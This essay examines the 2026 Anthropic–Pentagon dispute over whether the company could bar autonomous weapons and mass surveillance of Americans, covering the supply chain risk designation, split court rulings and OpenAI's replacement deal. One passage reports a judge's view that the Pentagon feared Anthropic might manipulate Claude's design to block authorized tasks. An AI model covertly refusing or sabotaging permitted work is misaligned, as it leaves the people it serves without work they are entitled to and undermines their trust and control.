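A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company can help a democracy gain military superiority while also restraining it. They disagreed over whether Anthropic could rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans or had to allow all lawful uses. The contract at issue was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

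The two positions differ because a promise to obey the law would not rule out all mass surveillance of citizens. An agency can lawfully buy people's location records from a data broker, and Claude could turn millions of these records into a detailed picture of how each person lives.

In February, the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Pentagon relied on two separate legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

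On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair process beforehand, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defense work.

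Seventeen former officials from both parties asked the appeals court in October to reconsider its ruling. They warned that it would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. If they are right, the ruling could make other companies afraid to ask for limits.

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and that a commander needs to know a weapon will work in battle even if its maker dislikes the war. Amodei himself thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. But the Pentagon's argument is weaker when the dispute is over surveillance of those same voters.

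Anthropic contributed to American military power, since Claude was proposing targets in Iran during the dispute. The company also kept its limits, but other companies were ready to replace it. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break in February. Altman said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so it may have preserved part of what Anthropic wanted. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and was starting to use advanced models tuned for the military (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

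A company can refuse to supply its model for a particular use, but it can prevent that use only while no other company offers a good enough model. Anthropic had some bargaining power because commanders depended on Claude, but lost much of it as other models improved. Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier, for example by banning the bulk purchase of Americans' data.
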